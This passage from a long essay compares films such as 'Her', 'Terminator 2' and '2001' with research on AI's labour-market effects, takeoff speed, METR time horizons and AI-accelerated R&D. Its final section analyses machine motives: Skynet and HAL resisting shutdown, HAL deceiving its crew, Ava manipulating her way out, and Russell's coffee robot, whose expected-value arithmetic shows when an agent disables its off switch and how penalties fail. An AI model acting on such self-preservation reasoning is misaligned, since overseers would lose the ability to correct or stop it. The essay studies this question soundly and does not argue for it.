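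He allowed one exception, which was that losers with a lot of debt might have to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but the second half of the memo is largely about debt, so the disagreement is narrower than his article suggests. He also wrote that Citrini hadn't stressed the replacement of workers, but layoffs drive the entire spiral in the memo.

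In the trading firm Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), strategist Frank Flight made a similar argument about demand. He pointed out that total output and total spending are equal by definition, so if output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. This is a good objection to what Citrini called "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. It doesn't rule out the recession, because output does eventually fall in the memo. As Flight acknowledged, the owners of AI companies would probably save more of each extra dollar than the workers who lost it. But for the economy to shrink for long, the owners would also have to run out of things worth investing in, and governments would have to fail to tax and redistribute the gains.

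He also argued that the need for computing would slow the replacement of workers. Automating office work would take vastly more computing than people were using in early 2026. If demand pushed up the price until computing cost more than labour for some tasks, firms would keep people on those tasks. How much this protects workers depends on the task. Computing would have to become about 1,000 times as expensive before it was cheaper to have a person write Theodore's letters. But at $20 per million tokens, an agent that produced 50 million tokens on a project would cost $1,000, and a person who could do the project in a day would usually cost less.

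Flight expected people to adopt AI along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the easy uses ran out. He cited a survey in which the share of Americans who used generative AI for work every day looked stable, and figures showing that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. This was fair evidence about early 2026, but it is weaker evidence about 2027 and 2028, when most of the damage in the memo happens. He also thought AI would complement workers in many areas, as Microsoft Office had, but that comparison helps only while AI, like Office, needs someone to operate it.

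Economic history partly supports the memo. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, described the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person rose but wages stagnated. The pause shows that workers can wait decades for their share of a new technology's gains. But Britain's economy grew during that period, so the pause is better evidence for a future of unequal growth than for a crash.

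The memo's unemployment figure is oddly low, considering what its machines can do. Citrini wrote that the best AI agents of 2028 are much smarter than almost all people at almost everything and keep getting cheaper, yet unemployment of 10.2% would be only slightly above the American peak of 2009. The memo probably has businesses reorganising too quickly, but if such AI existed and businesses had time to use it fully, far more than a tenth of workers would be in trouble.

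### The record so far

By 2026, economists had several years of data on how generative AI was affecting jobs. They found clear effects on some groups of workers but very little effect in the economy as a whole.

American firms have been slow to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used it in the past two weeks, and the share that said yes rose from about 4% in late 2023 to about 9% in mid-2025. Even these figures may exaggerate the change, since a firm where someone drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its call centre. Adoption is much faster in "Her", where everyone seems to have an AI operating system within months, and in Citrini's memo.

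The most worrying evidence concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment by age. After generative AI became widespread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. The declines were largest where people used AI to automate tasks. Pay hardly changed, and overall employment in the economy kept growing.

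Other things could have caused some of this. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic were cutting back. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing more and less exposed workers within the same firm, and by repeating the analysis without technology companies. The pattern remained, which makes AI a likely cause, but the study can't prove it because nobody assigned AI to occupations at random.

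Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reached a much calmer conclusion in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average. But they found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the Budget Lab at Yale also found little effect. Since ChatGPT's release, the mix of American occupations had changed only a little faster than it did when computers and the internet were spreading.

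These results may be consistent with each other. A firm can stop hiring juniors without firing anyone or cutting anyone's pay, and young people in exposed jobs are too small a share of the workforce to change the national figures much. The Danish data also come from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks.

Freelance writers are the closest real workers to Theodore. They sell separate pieces of text to customers who can switch to a machine overnight, without reorganising a company. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) compared freelancers in writing-related occupations on the site Upwork with others whose work ChatGPT affected less, before and after its release. Those in writing-related occupations got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. A record of excellent work didn't protect them, so Theodore's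 talent might not protect him either.

Demand for new work fell further. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, examined more than a million job posts on a large freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for work it could easily automate had fallen 21% relative to posts for work that relied on manual skills. Posts for writing fell the most, by about 30%. These clients were responding to the first version of ChatGPT, which wrote far worse than the models of 2026 and couldn't do what Samantha does.

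Programming shows how a bottleneck can limit AI's effects. AI can help people write code much faster, but someone still has to decide what is worth building, test it and persuade people to try it. If those tasks take as long as before, the amount of software that reaches the public will grow much less than the amount of code.

### Why partial automation can't settle the question

Optimists often cite results like these as evidence that AI will complement workers, and they may be right about the next few years. But evidence from partial automation can't show what human-level AI would do to jobs, because the last steps of automation can have the opposite effect from the earlier ones.

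If a job has ten steps that each take a person the same time, the worker can produce about 11% more per hour once a machine takes over the first step. When the machine has taken over five steps, the worker produces twice as much as at the start, and when it has taken over nine, ten times as much. An economist studying this job would see the worker's productivity rise every time, and if customers wanted enough of the product, the worker's wage would probably rise too. But when the machine takes over the tenth step, the employer no longer needs the worker, and nothing in the first nine observations would have shown that this would happen.

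In Hanson's model, too, wages rise before they fall. So we would expect healthy wages in 2026 whether AI will always complement human workers or will replace nearly all of them in 2040. Human-level AI could by definition do most of the tasks that limit programmers' output, including testing and deciding what to build. Some limits would remain, such as the time customers have to use the software.

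The same caution applies to pessimists. A fall in freelance writing shows that customers will replace writers when a cheap substitute appears, but not that the writers stayed unemployed, since many could have moved to work that AI couldn't yet do. Human-level AI would leave workers fewer jobs to move to, so what happened to tellers and video store clerks is a poor guide. As Citrini wrote, technology has always created new jobs, but until now every one of them needed a person to do it.

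### Is replacement a science fiction idea?

Some economists dispute the assumption that AI must replace workers. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argued that AI could help people use their judgement, learn skills faster and take on new tasks. They blamed the neglect of such uses partly on badly aligned incentives and partly on a "pervasive pro-automation ideology". Acemoglu told Axios (*Tech industry "gripped" by sci-fi vision of AI*) that AI researchers had imagined a machine like the human brain from the start and never took up the alternatives. Instead, he said, a "replacing humans agenda" took hold, and it gets a lot of support from science fiction.

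He and his colleagues offered spreadsheets as an example of the alternative, because they made accountants and consultants more productive. In another example, developers in China added a voice chatbot to a delivery app so that workers with hearing loss could deal with customers. Those workers then did as well as their colleagues. The three economists also pointed out that technology creates new occupations. David Autor estimated that about six in ten American workers in 2018 had jobs that didn't exist in 1940.

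Their argument is a useful correction to all three portrayals in this section's stories, whose characters mostly treat the machines' effects as something that just happens to them. Governments can tax machines and labour differently, and developers can choose which products to build. But replacing workers would appeal to employers even without stories like "R.U.R.", because a firm that can get a letter for 1.4 cents has a reason to stop paying $15. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves count cost-cutting among the reasons for automation.

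Their proposals also depend on what AI can't do. The economist Joshua Gans complained in *WTF is pro-worker AI* (Gans) that he didn't know what the term meant, even after reading a paper that claimed to explain it. The term gets harder to define as AI improves. A chatbot that helps a courier talk to customers makes the courier's labour more valuable as long as the company needs a courier. But a company that can buy software to do nearly all of its staff's mental work can use it to assist them or replace them, whatever its designers intended. Designing AI to help workers could therefore make a large difference before AI reaches human level, but much less afterwards, unless laws or customers give employers a reason to keep people on.

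## How fast machines improve: overnight awakening or gradual progress

Workers and governments would find it much easier to adapt to human-level AI if it arrived over twenty years rather than a month, and films differ on how fast it would come. In "Terminator 2", Skynet becomes self-aware 25 days after it goes into service in August 1997. In "Her", the operating systems start out sorting email and outgrow humanity within months. In "A.I.", companies bring out better robots over many years, but each robot stays much as it was when it left the factory. The robot boy David still wants his mother's love some two thousand years after she activated him.

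Skynet's rise is the most famous of the three and the vaguest. Its "geometric rate" of learning only means that its knowledge grows by the same factor in each equal period, which can be slow, since savings earning 2% interest also grow geometrically. The film explains the jump better in a subplot where engineers at the company behind Skynet copy a chip from a Terminator sent back from the future, which lets them skip the decades of work such a machine would normally require. skluug, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the "Terminator" story a fairly faithful picture of a theory that some AI researchers take seriously, in which a single system quickly becomes able to endanger everyone. Yudkowsky is the theory's best-known defender, and Hanson has criticised it since 2008.

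### The argument for a sudden surge

Hanson and Yudkowsky were both writing for the blog Overcoming Bias when they began a long public argument about how fast machines would improve. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Dai and Crowley) dates the argument to late 2008 and lists a live rematch at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011. The institute where Yudkowsky worked later published the exchange as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The "foom" in the title is a sound effect for a sudden explosion in capability.

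Yudkowsky built on Good's idea of machines that design better machines, which Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes as a process that can repeat. He compared it to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who spends the interest gains the same amount every year, but someone who buys more bonds with it gets exponential growth. Human researchers already produce roughly exponential progress with brains that hardly change. If the researchers were machines that improved along with their results, he saw no reason for progress to keep its old pace. He expected it either to die out, because each improvement led to too few others, or to speed up sharply. He thought progress would settle at a pace in between, which people could keep up with, only if returns diminished at an improbably exact rate.

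He also listed several things that could set off a surge. A slowly improving AI might suddenly get far more computing power, by renting it or by taking over poorly secured computers on the internet. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself. Computer chips also switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a program that used them well might think much faster than a person. He expected the biggest jump to come when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. He saw some support for this in evolution, since human and chimpanzee brains are quite similar but only humans build cities. He thought the surge would happen in one place, because the system making the discoveries would benefit from them first, and that it would take weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

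A simple equation shows a weakness in this argument. Let *y* be an AI's capability, and suppose it grows according to dy/dt = m·yᵏ, where *m* sets the initial pace and *k* measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. The percentage growth rate falls over time if *k* is below 1 and stays constant if *k* is exactly 1, which gives exponential growth. If *k* is above 1, the rate keeps rising, and capability in the equation becomes infinite on a definite date. But that date may be far away. If capability starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, a *k* of 1.1 makes it infinite after ten years. After the first year, capability would be 2.87, compared with 2.72 under exponential growth, and few people would notice the difference.

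Yudkowsky could be right that self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion but wrong that it would take only weeks. He refused to predict exact numbers because he expected real progress to include bottlenecks and lucky breaks that no model would capture. That is reasonable, but it makes it hard for him to rule out a slower explosion.

### The argument for many small advances

Hanson expected AI to develop more like farming or industry. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, summarises his view with an example in which gears lead to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. Different people make each advance, over decades or centuries, and others build on it.

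Hanson set out his reasons again in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thinks the dispute depends largely on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in big pieces. He said that "most innovation is lots of little things", with an occasional bigger one. For example, a graph of the best locomotive available each year rises fairly smoothly. Similarly, the few most-cited papers in every academic field account for a fairly small share of all citations. Big ideas also need many smaller ones before they work, which smooths progress further.

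Hanson applied this to intelligence. He thinks a mind is a large collection of tools, most of them useful for only some tasks, so no single insight could improve them all. He reads the research on human evolution differently from Yudkowsky, and believes language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain. He said he would reconsider if someone found an important difference in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. He also accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a large single advance, but no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

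Whether progress comes in a few large jumps or many small steps affects how much warning people would get. If human-level AI were 200 years away on average but could arrive all at once at any time, it would have a 0.5% chance of arriving next year, and Hanson agreed that this would justify preparing early. If it needed thousands of separate advances, people could see how many were still missing. Hanson's own timelines were far too long, but he could still be right that many advances were needed even if he misjudged how many remained.

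Recent evidence from AI research supports him on the size of the steps. The Decoder reported on METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contributors made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, averaging about 4.4% each. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed.

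This doesn't rule out a surge, because an AI that could make 82 small improvements in an afternoon would progress just as suddenly as one that had a single brilliant idea. Hanson's stronger point is that if improvements are spread across many companies, no single system gets far enough ahead to take over. So far, this has mostly been true. The AI Futures Project put the leading company's advantage in 2025 at two months at most, though outsiders find such a lead hard to judge because it consists partly of unreleased models.

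### What the measurements show

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of the speed of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI systems. A curve fitted to each AI's results shows how its chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. Its 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Across models released since 2019, the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months.

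Later estimates showed faster progress. When METR (2026) published a larger set of tasks in January, horizons since 2024 appeared to be doubling every 89 days. Some of the change came from remeasuring the same models. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper because GPT-4 is older. Other estimates of the doubling time in recent years are close to four months.

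The blog post *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that companies had temporarily sped up progress by spending much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a large share of computing budgets. By November 2026, no slowdown was obvious. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially on a new version of METR's test, which adds much longer tasks.

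*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much the trend depends on METR's human timings, since people sometimes failed the tasks and some timings were only estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. METR's trend is therefore more reliable than any claim that a particular model can do, say, a 12-hour task.

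Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years, a fairly steady pace. Like METR's trend, this looks more like the gradual improvement of a product line than an overnight awakening.

Individual tests can still show sudden leaps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI scored about 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%. But any test covers a limited range of difficulty, so an AI that improves steadily can go from failing nearly all of it to passing most of it in a few months. Scores also depend on the software around the model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that used features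 designed by OpenAI.

### Why a time horizon doesn't measure intelligence

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an AI's time horizon describes how hard a task is, and that AI systems usually finish much faster than people do. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the AI can do everything a person could do in that time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

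The tasks also cover only part of what people mean by intelligence. Most involve software, machine learning or computer security, and a program can check the answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends but very different horizons in other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its ordinary on-screen interface. The people METR timed were also new to each task, like newly hired freelancers, so an experienced employee might need much less time.

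Even within software, doubling the horizon doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that took them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in the past may have come from AI moving through this easier range.

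AI has more trouble with the work that most resembles research. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on software tasks doesn't show that an AI has good judgement, just as finishing a week of human arithmetic in seconds didn't show that an early computer was intelligent.

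### Skynet's 25 days

METR's trend can still show how unusual the films are. If the time horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days. The table gives this factor for Skynet's 25 days, six months (a rough figure for "Her") and a full year.

| Doubling time | Growth in 25 days | Growth in six months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.21 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |
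| Four months | 1.15 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Seven months | 1.08 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

If the length of the tasks an AI can do doubles every four months, an AI that could do one-hour tasks on 4 August could do tasks of about 69 minutes on 29 August. To go from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year of 2,000 hours in those 25 days, Skynet would need about 11 doublings, or one every 2.3 days. That is about 50 times the real pace. At the four-month pace, the same progress would take about three years and eight months.

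"Her" is only slightly easier to believe. Samantha is already about as capable as a person when Theodore installs her, and after six months at the pace of real systems she could do tasks nearly three times as long. That change would be noticeable in a colleague, but it is far smaller than an upgrade that lets her live without matter. The robots in "A.I." would improve enormously over a decade at any of these rates, so if anything the film shows products improving too slowly.

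The table doesn't rule out a sudden change in behaviour. "Terminator 2" doesn't establish how capable Skynet was on the first day. If it was already almost able to resist its operators, a 15% improvement might have been enough. Operators could watch a system improve smoothly for years and still be surprised when it became able to do something dangerous.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

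All these calculations assume that the pace stays the same, but Yudkowsky argues that it won't. By 2026, there was evidence to test his argument, most of it from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote code themselves until about 2023. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files.

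In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the percentages relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also said it hadn't found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The work that people still do can slow the rest, as it does in programming.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. They disagreed with Good that an explosion must follow once machines can design better machines, because new ideas might get harder to find. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three quantities is greater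 than 1:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort increases
- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled, so the paper sets the first quantity at 1. Using Epoch's index, it estimates the third at about 6.5. The second therefore has to be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means an AI that scores one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

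They then compared this with what Anthropic's engineers had reported. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers who used a recent Claude model thought it made them four times as productive. Even that estimate, which was probably exaggerated, works out to about 9% a point, below the threshold. To reach 15% a point, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

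Cunningham and colleagues acknowledged that the estimate is rough. They had almost no direct evidence on the second quantity, which seems to be rising. Two of them wrote in a note published by METR (2026) that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Progress could be self-sustaining before anyone noticed, according to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which modelled the same feedback. The earlier example with a *k* of 1.1 shows how, since the two curves barely separate in the first year.

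The METR estimate that led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward in November 2026 was higher than what Anthropic had reported in September. METR based the estimate on an 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speedup, and attributed most of it to AI.

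Anthropic had recently put its speed-up at 1.7 times in the technical report for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher partly because it included newer models that the public couldn't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once in early 2026, with no lasting change of pace. He considered the situation grim and thought the report should surprise nobody, although it did surprise METR's own team.

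METR's figure warrants caution. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the staff answered quickly and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

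Even if progress has doubled in speed, it may not keep accelerating, because AI might give research a single large boost and then run out of easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick only the apples on the lower branches. In METR's study of the NanoGPT contest, six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily, and they added little. Companies could also run short of computers for experiments. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic in the following 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

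AI may instead get better very quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, and much more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues considered this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all abilities. It would fit METR's finding that models design poor tests, and Naam's complaint that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. Skynet and Samantha get better at everything at once, and no well-known film shows a machine that improves this unevenly.

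This evidence partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. AI is helping to build AI and has probably sped up progress considerably at one company, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. But the gains have come from many small improvements made by people and machines together over months, which is closer to what Hanson described. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, Skynet's horizon would grow by a factor of only 1.33 in 25 days. Over three years, though, it would grow by a factor of about 260,000, so even gradual progress could leave society very little time to adapt.

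### New versions instead of growing minds

Samantha differs from real AI systems in how she improves as well as how fast. She learns from every conversation and becomes someone different while Theodore is at work. In 2026, companies usually trained a model, tested it and released it, and the numbers that stored what it had learned then stayed fixed. An AI system could keep notes about a user and read them later, but it became substantially more capable only when the company replaced its model with a new version.

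This is much closer to "A.I.", where getting a better robot means building a different one. Anthropic's recent models fit the pattern. METR's report calls three of Anthropic's unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, they finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. When people say that AI is improving itself, they usually mean that one model is helping to build the next.

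Growth like Samantha's in "Her" may become possible. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI research might produce algorithms that learn efficiently and change a model's stored numbers while people use it. They think this could quickly turn narrow progress into broader progress, which would also make the speed of Samantha's growth easier to believe.

For now, AI models come in separate versions, so developers have a chance to test each one before releasing it, which nobody in "Her" seems able to do. But separate versions can also make gradual progress look like an awakening. If a company uses a series of increasingly capable models internally for six months and then releases only the latest, the public will see all of that progress in one day.

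## What machines want: malice, survival and badly specified goals

How much harm a fast-improving machine could do depends partly on its goals. Writers have given rebellious machines several motives, some much more plausible than others, though viewers tend to remember the machines as hateful.

An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals only as a means to something else. A machine that protects itself might value its existence for its own sake, or only because it still has a job to do. The two look the same on screen, since either might kill someone who reaches for its off switch, but different things would make them safe.

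| Motive | What the machine is after | What would end the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hatred or revenge | People's suffering or death | Only stopping the machine |
| Inborn will to live | Its own existence | A believable promise never to switch it off |
| Survival as a means | Some other goal | Finishing the task, or giving the machine a different goal |
| Conflicting or badly specified orders | Whatever its orders literally require | Correcting the orders |

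### The robots, Skynet, HAL and Ava

The robots in "R.U.R." come closest to hatred. Radius, a leader with a better brain than most robots, refuses to take orders and says he wants to be master over people. After the massacre, the robots tell the surviving builder that history shows anyone who wants to be like a human has to kill and rule. Survival doesn't explain their behaviour well, because they can't reproduce and yet they kill the engineers who know most about making robots. They then beg the builder, who doesn't know how, to work it out again. skluug gave purer examples of hatred from other science fiction, such as the speech in "The Matrix" that calls humanity a plague, and the computer AM in the story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream".

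Skynet's motive is less clear. In the first "Terminator" film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat" and decided to exterminate them. In the second, it attacks when its operators try to switch it off. In both accounts Skynet acts to survive, but neither film explains what it wants to survive for. If it still had its original goal of defending the United States, killing every American would defeat that goal.

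Kubrick left room for at least three readings of HAL. HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise, which suggests that it kills to protect the mission. While Bowman is disconnecting it, HAL says that it is afraid, which suggests that it wants to live. The third reading is that its orders conflicted, which the sequel, "2010" (1984), explains most fully. HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, discovers that officials ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the mission from Bowman and his colleague, although HAL's basic function was to report information accurately. Killing the astronauts would have let HAL obey both orders, because they could no longer ask it questions. In the sequel, HAL also helps the crew escape after Chandra admits that doing so will probably destroy it, which is evidence against an inborn will to live. But a different director made "2010", so it is weak evidence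 of what Kubrick intended.

AISafety.info, a website that explains the risks of AI to beginners, lists HAL and Ava among the fictional AIs with restricted or ambiguous aims. Ava could be doing the task Nathan set her, which was to use Caleb to escape. She could also be trying to survive, since Nathan plans to replace her with a newer model, or taking revenge on him. The ending suggests that she has some wish of her own. Earlier, she tells Caleb that she would go to a busy city crossing if she ever got out, and in the last scene she is standing at one, which Nathan's task didn't require.

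Stories in which badly specified goals cause harm without a villain are much older than computers. AISafety.info cites King Midas and the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who get exactly what they ask for and regret it. In Asimov's story "Liar!", a robot that must never harm a human will hurt someone whether it tells them the truth or hides it.

### Rebellion as a projection

Sceptics think most of these motives are human ones, wrongly attributed to machines. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance because the two went together in our evolution as primates. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and intelligence spread because it served that instinct. The designers of an AI can supply its intelligence and choose its goal separately, so a machine could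 be brilliant and have no drive to survive.

Zador and LeCun concluded from other intelligent animals that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and female orangutans don't seek dominance, while males of both species sometimes fight over mates. Zador and LeCun added that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

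The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar argument in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), where he wrote that stories of AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He thought it telling that few people who predict disaster imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. His main point was that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He also expected engineers to build in safeguards with the same common sense they apply to table saws, and to have plenty of time because AI was progressing slowly, but progress has since been faster than he expected.

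The projection argument works well against the idea of a machine that becomes intelligent and immediately wants to rule. Čapek more or less agreed. His robots work obediently for years and rebel only after a scientist at the factory makes some of them more like people. The argument also counts against an inborn will to live, but modern AI systems learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up human habits without having evolved.

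But the argument doesn't address survival as a means to another goal. Although elephants show that intelligent animals needn't want to dominate each other, an elephant with something important to do might still try to avoid being shot.

### The coffee robot

Russell replied that a machine could resist being switched off without any instinct. He called Hollywood's idea of spontaneously evil machines "just silly" in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, then imagined a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so even though nobody gave it a wish to survive, it has a reason to disable its off switch, or even to get rid of anyone who might interfere.

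Suppose the robot has a 90% chance of delivering the coffee if it leaves the switch alone and a 99% chance if it disables the switch. (These figures assume that it fails 1% of the time for ordinary reasons, and that there is a one in eleven chance that someone turns it off on the way if the switch works.) If a delivered coffee is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the expected values are 0.90 and 0.99, so a robot that chooses the higher value disables the switch.

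The robot would gain 9% of the goal's value by disabling the switch whether the goal was coffee, a million dollars or a cured patient. This is why Russell and others expect agents with very different final goals to share some instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, a tendency called instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being switched off because its goal is to win, is another example.

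The conclusion needs several assumptions:

- The robot chooses whichever action gives it the best chance of reaching its goal.
- Its goal includes nothing about obeying people or leaving them unharmed.
- It knows about the switch, understands what the switch does and is able to disable it.
- Somebody might switch it off before it has finished.
- Disabling the switch costs the robot less than it gains.

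The robot's choice depends on the last assumption. If the designers set a penalty of 0.10 for tampering with the switch, disabling it is worth only 0.89, and the robot leaves it alone. The robot also does better by cooperating if there is more than a one in eleven chance that people will notice it disabling the switch and stop it before it delivers the coffee. The risk of being caught makes weak machines safer, but it also means that their good behaviour may be poor evidence of how a stronger machine would behave.

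A penalty works only against the tricks its designers thought of. Suppose the robot could instead send everyone to a meeting on another floor, which would raise its chance of success to 97%. If nobody had penalised that, the robot would do it.

Russell's preferred solution was to make the robot unsure what people want. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that its owner wants the coffee, which would be worth 1, and a 20% chance that fetching it would do damage worth minus 10, perhaps because the coffee machine has a dangerous fault. If the owner knows which is true and will switch the robot off only in the bad case, leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.8. Disabling it has an expected value of 0.8 minus 2, or minus 1.2, so the robot has a reason to keep its off switch working.

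This also assumes that the owner knows better than the robot and uses the switch sensibly, though Russell acknowledged that people are irrational and inconsistent. A robot that became certain about the coffee would go back to treating the switch as an obstacle, so he wanted machines never to become completely certain.

### How LeCun answered

When LeCun posted his article with Zador on Facebook in 2019, Russell, Yoshua Bengio and others argued with them in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a small mathematical model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. In that model, the robot's best plan always includes pressing the button. He said nobody could dispute this because it was "a simple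 mathematical observation".

LeCun didn't dispute the mathematics, but he thought it would matter only if people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared building such a machine to building a car without brakes, and gave five reasons not to worry.

His first was that the robot stops caring about survival once it has delivered the coffee, so people can switch it off then. This is true of a single cup, but many real jobs have no such end. Suppose the robot has to fetch a coffee every day for 100 days, with a one in eleven chance each day that someone switches it off for good. It will deliver about 10 coffees on average if it leaves the switch alone, and about 99 if it disables the switch. A penalty large enough for one cup would be far too small for this job. Another commenter, Elliot Olds, gave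 the more realistic example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market.

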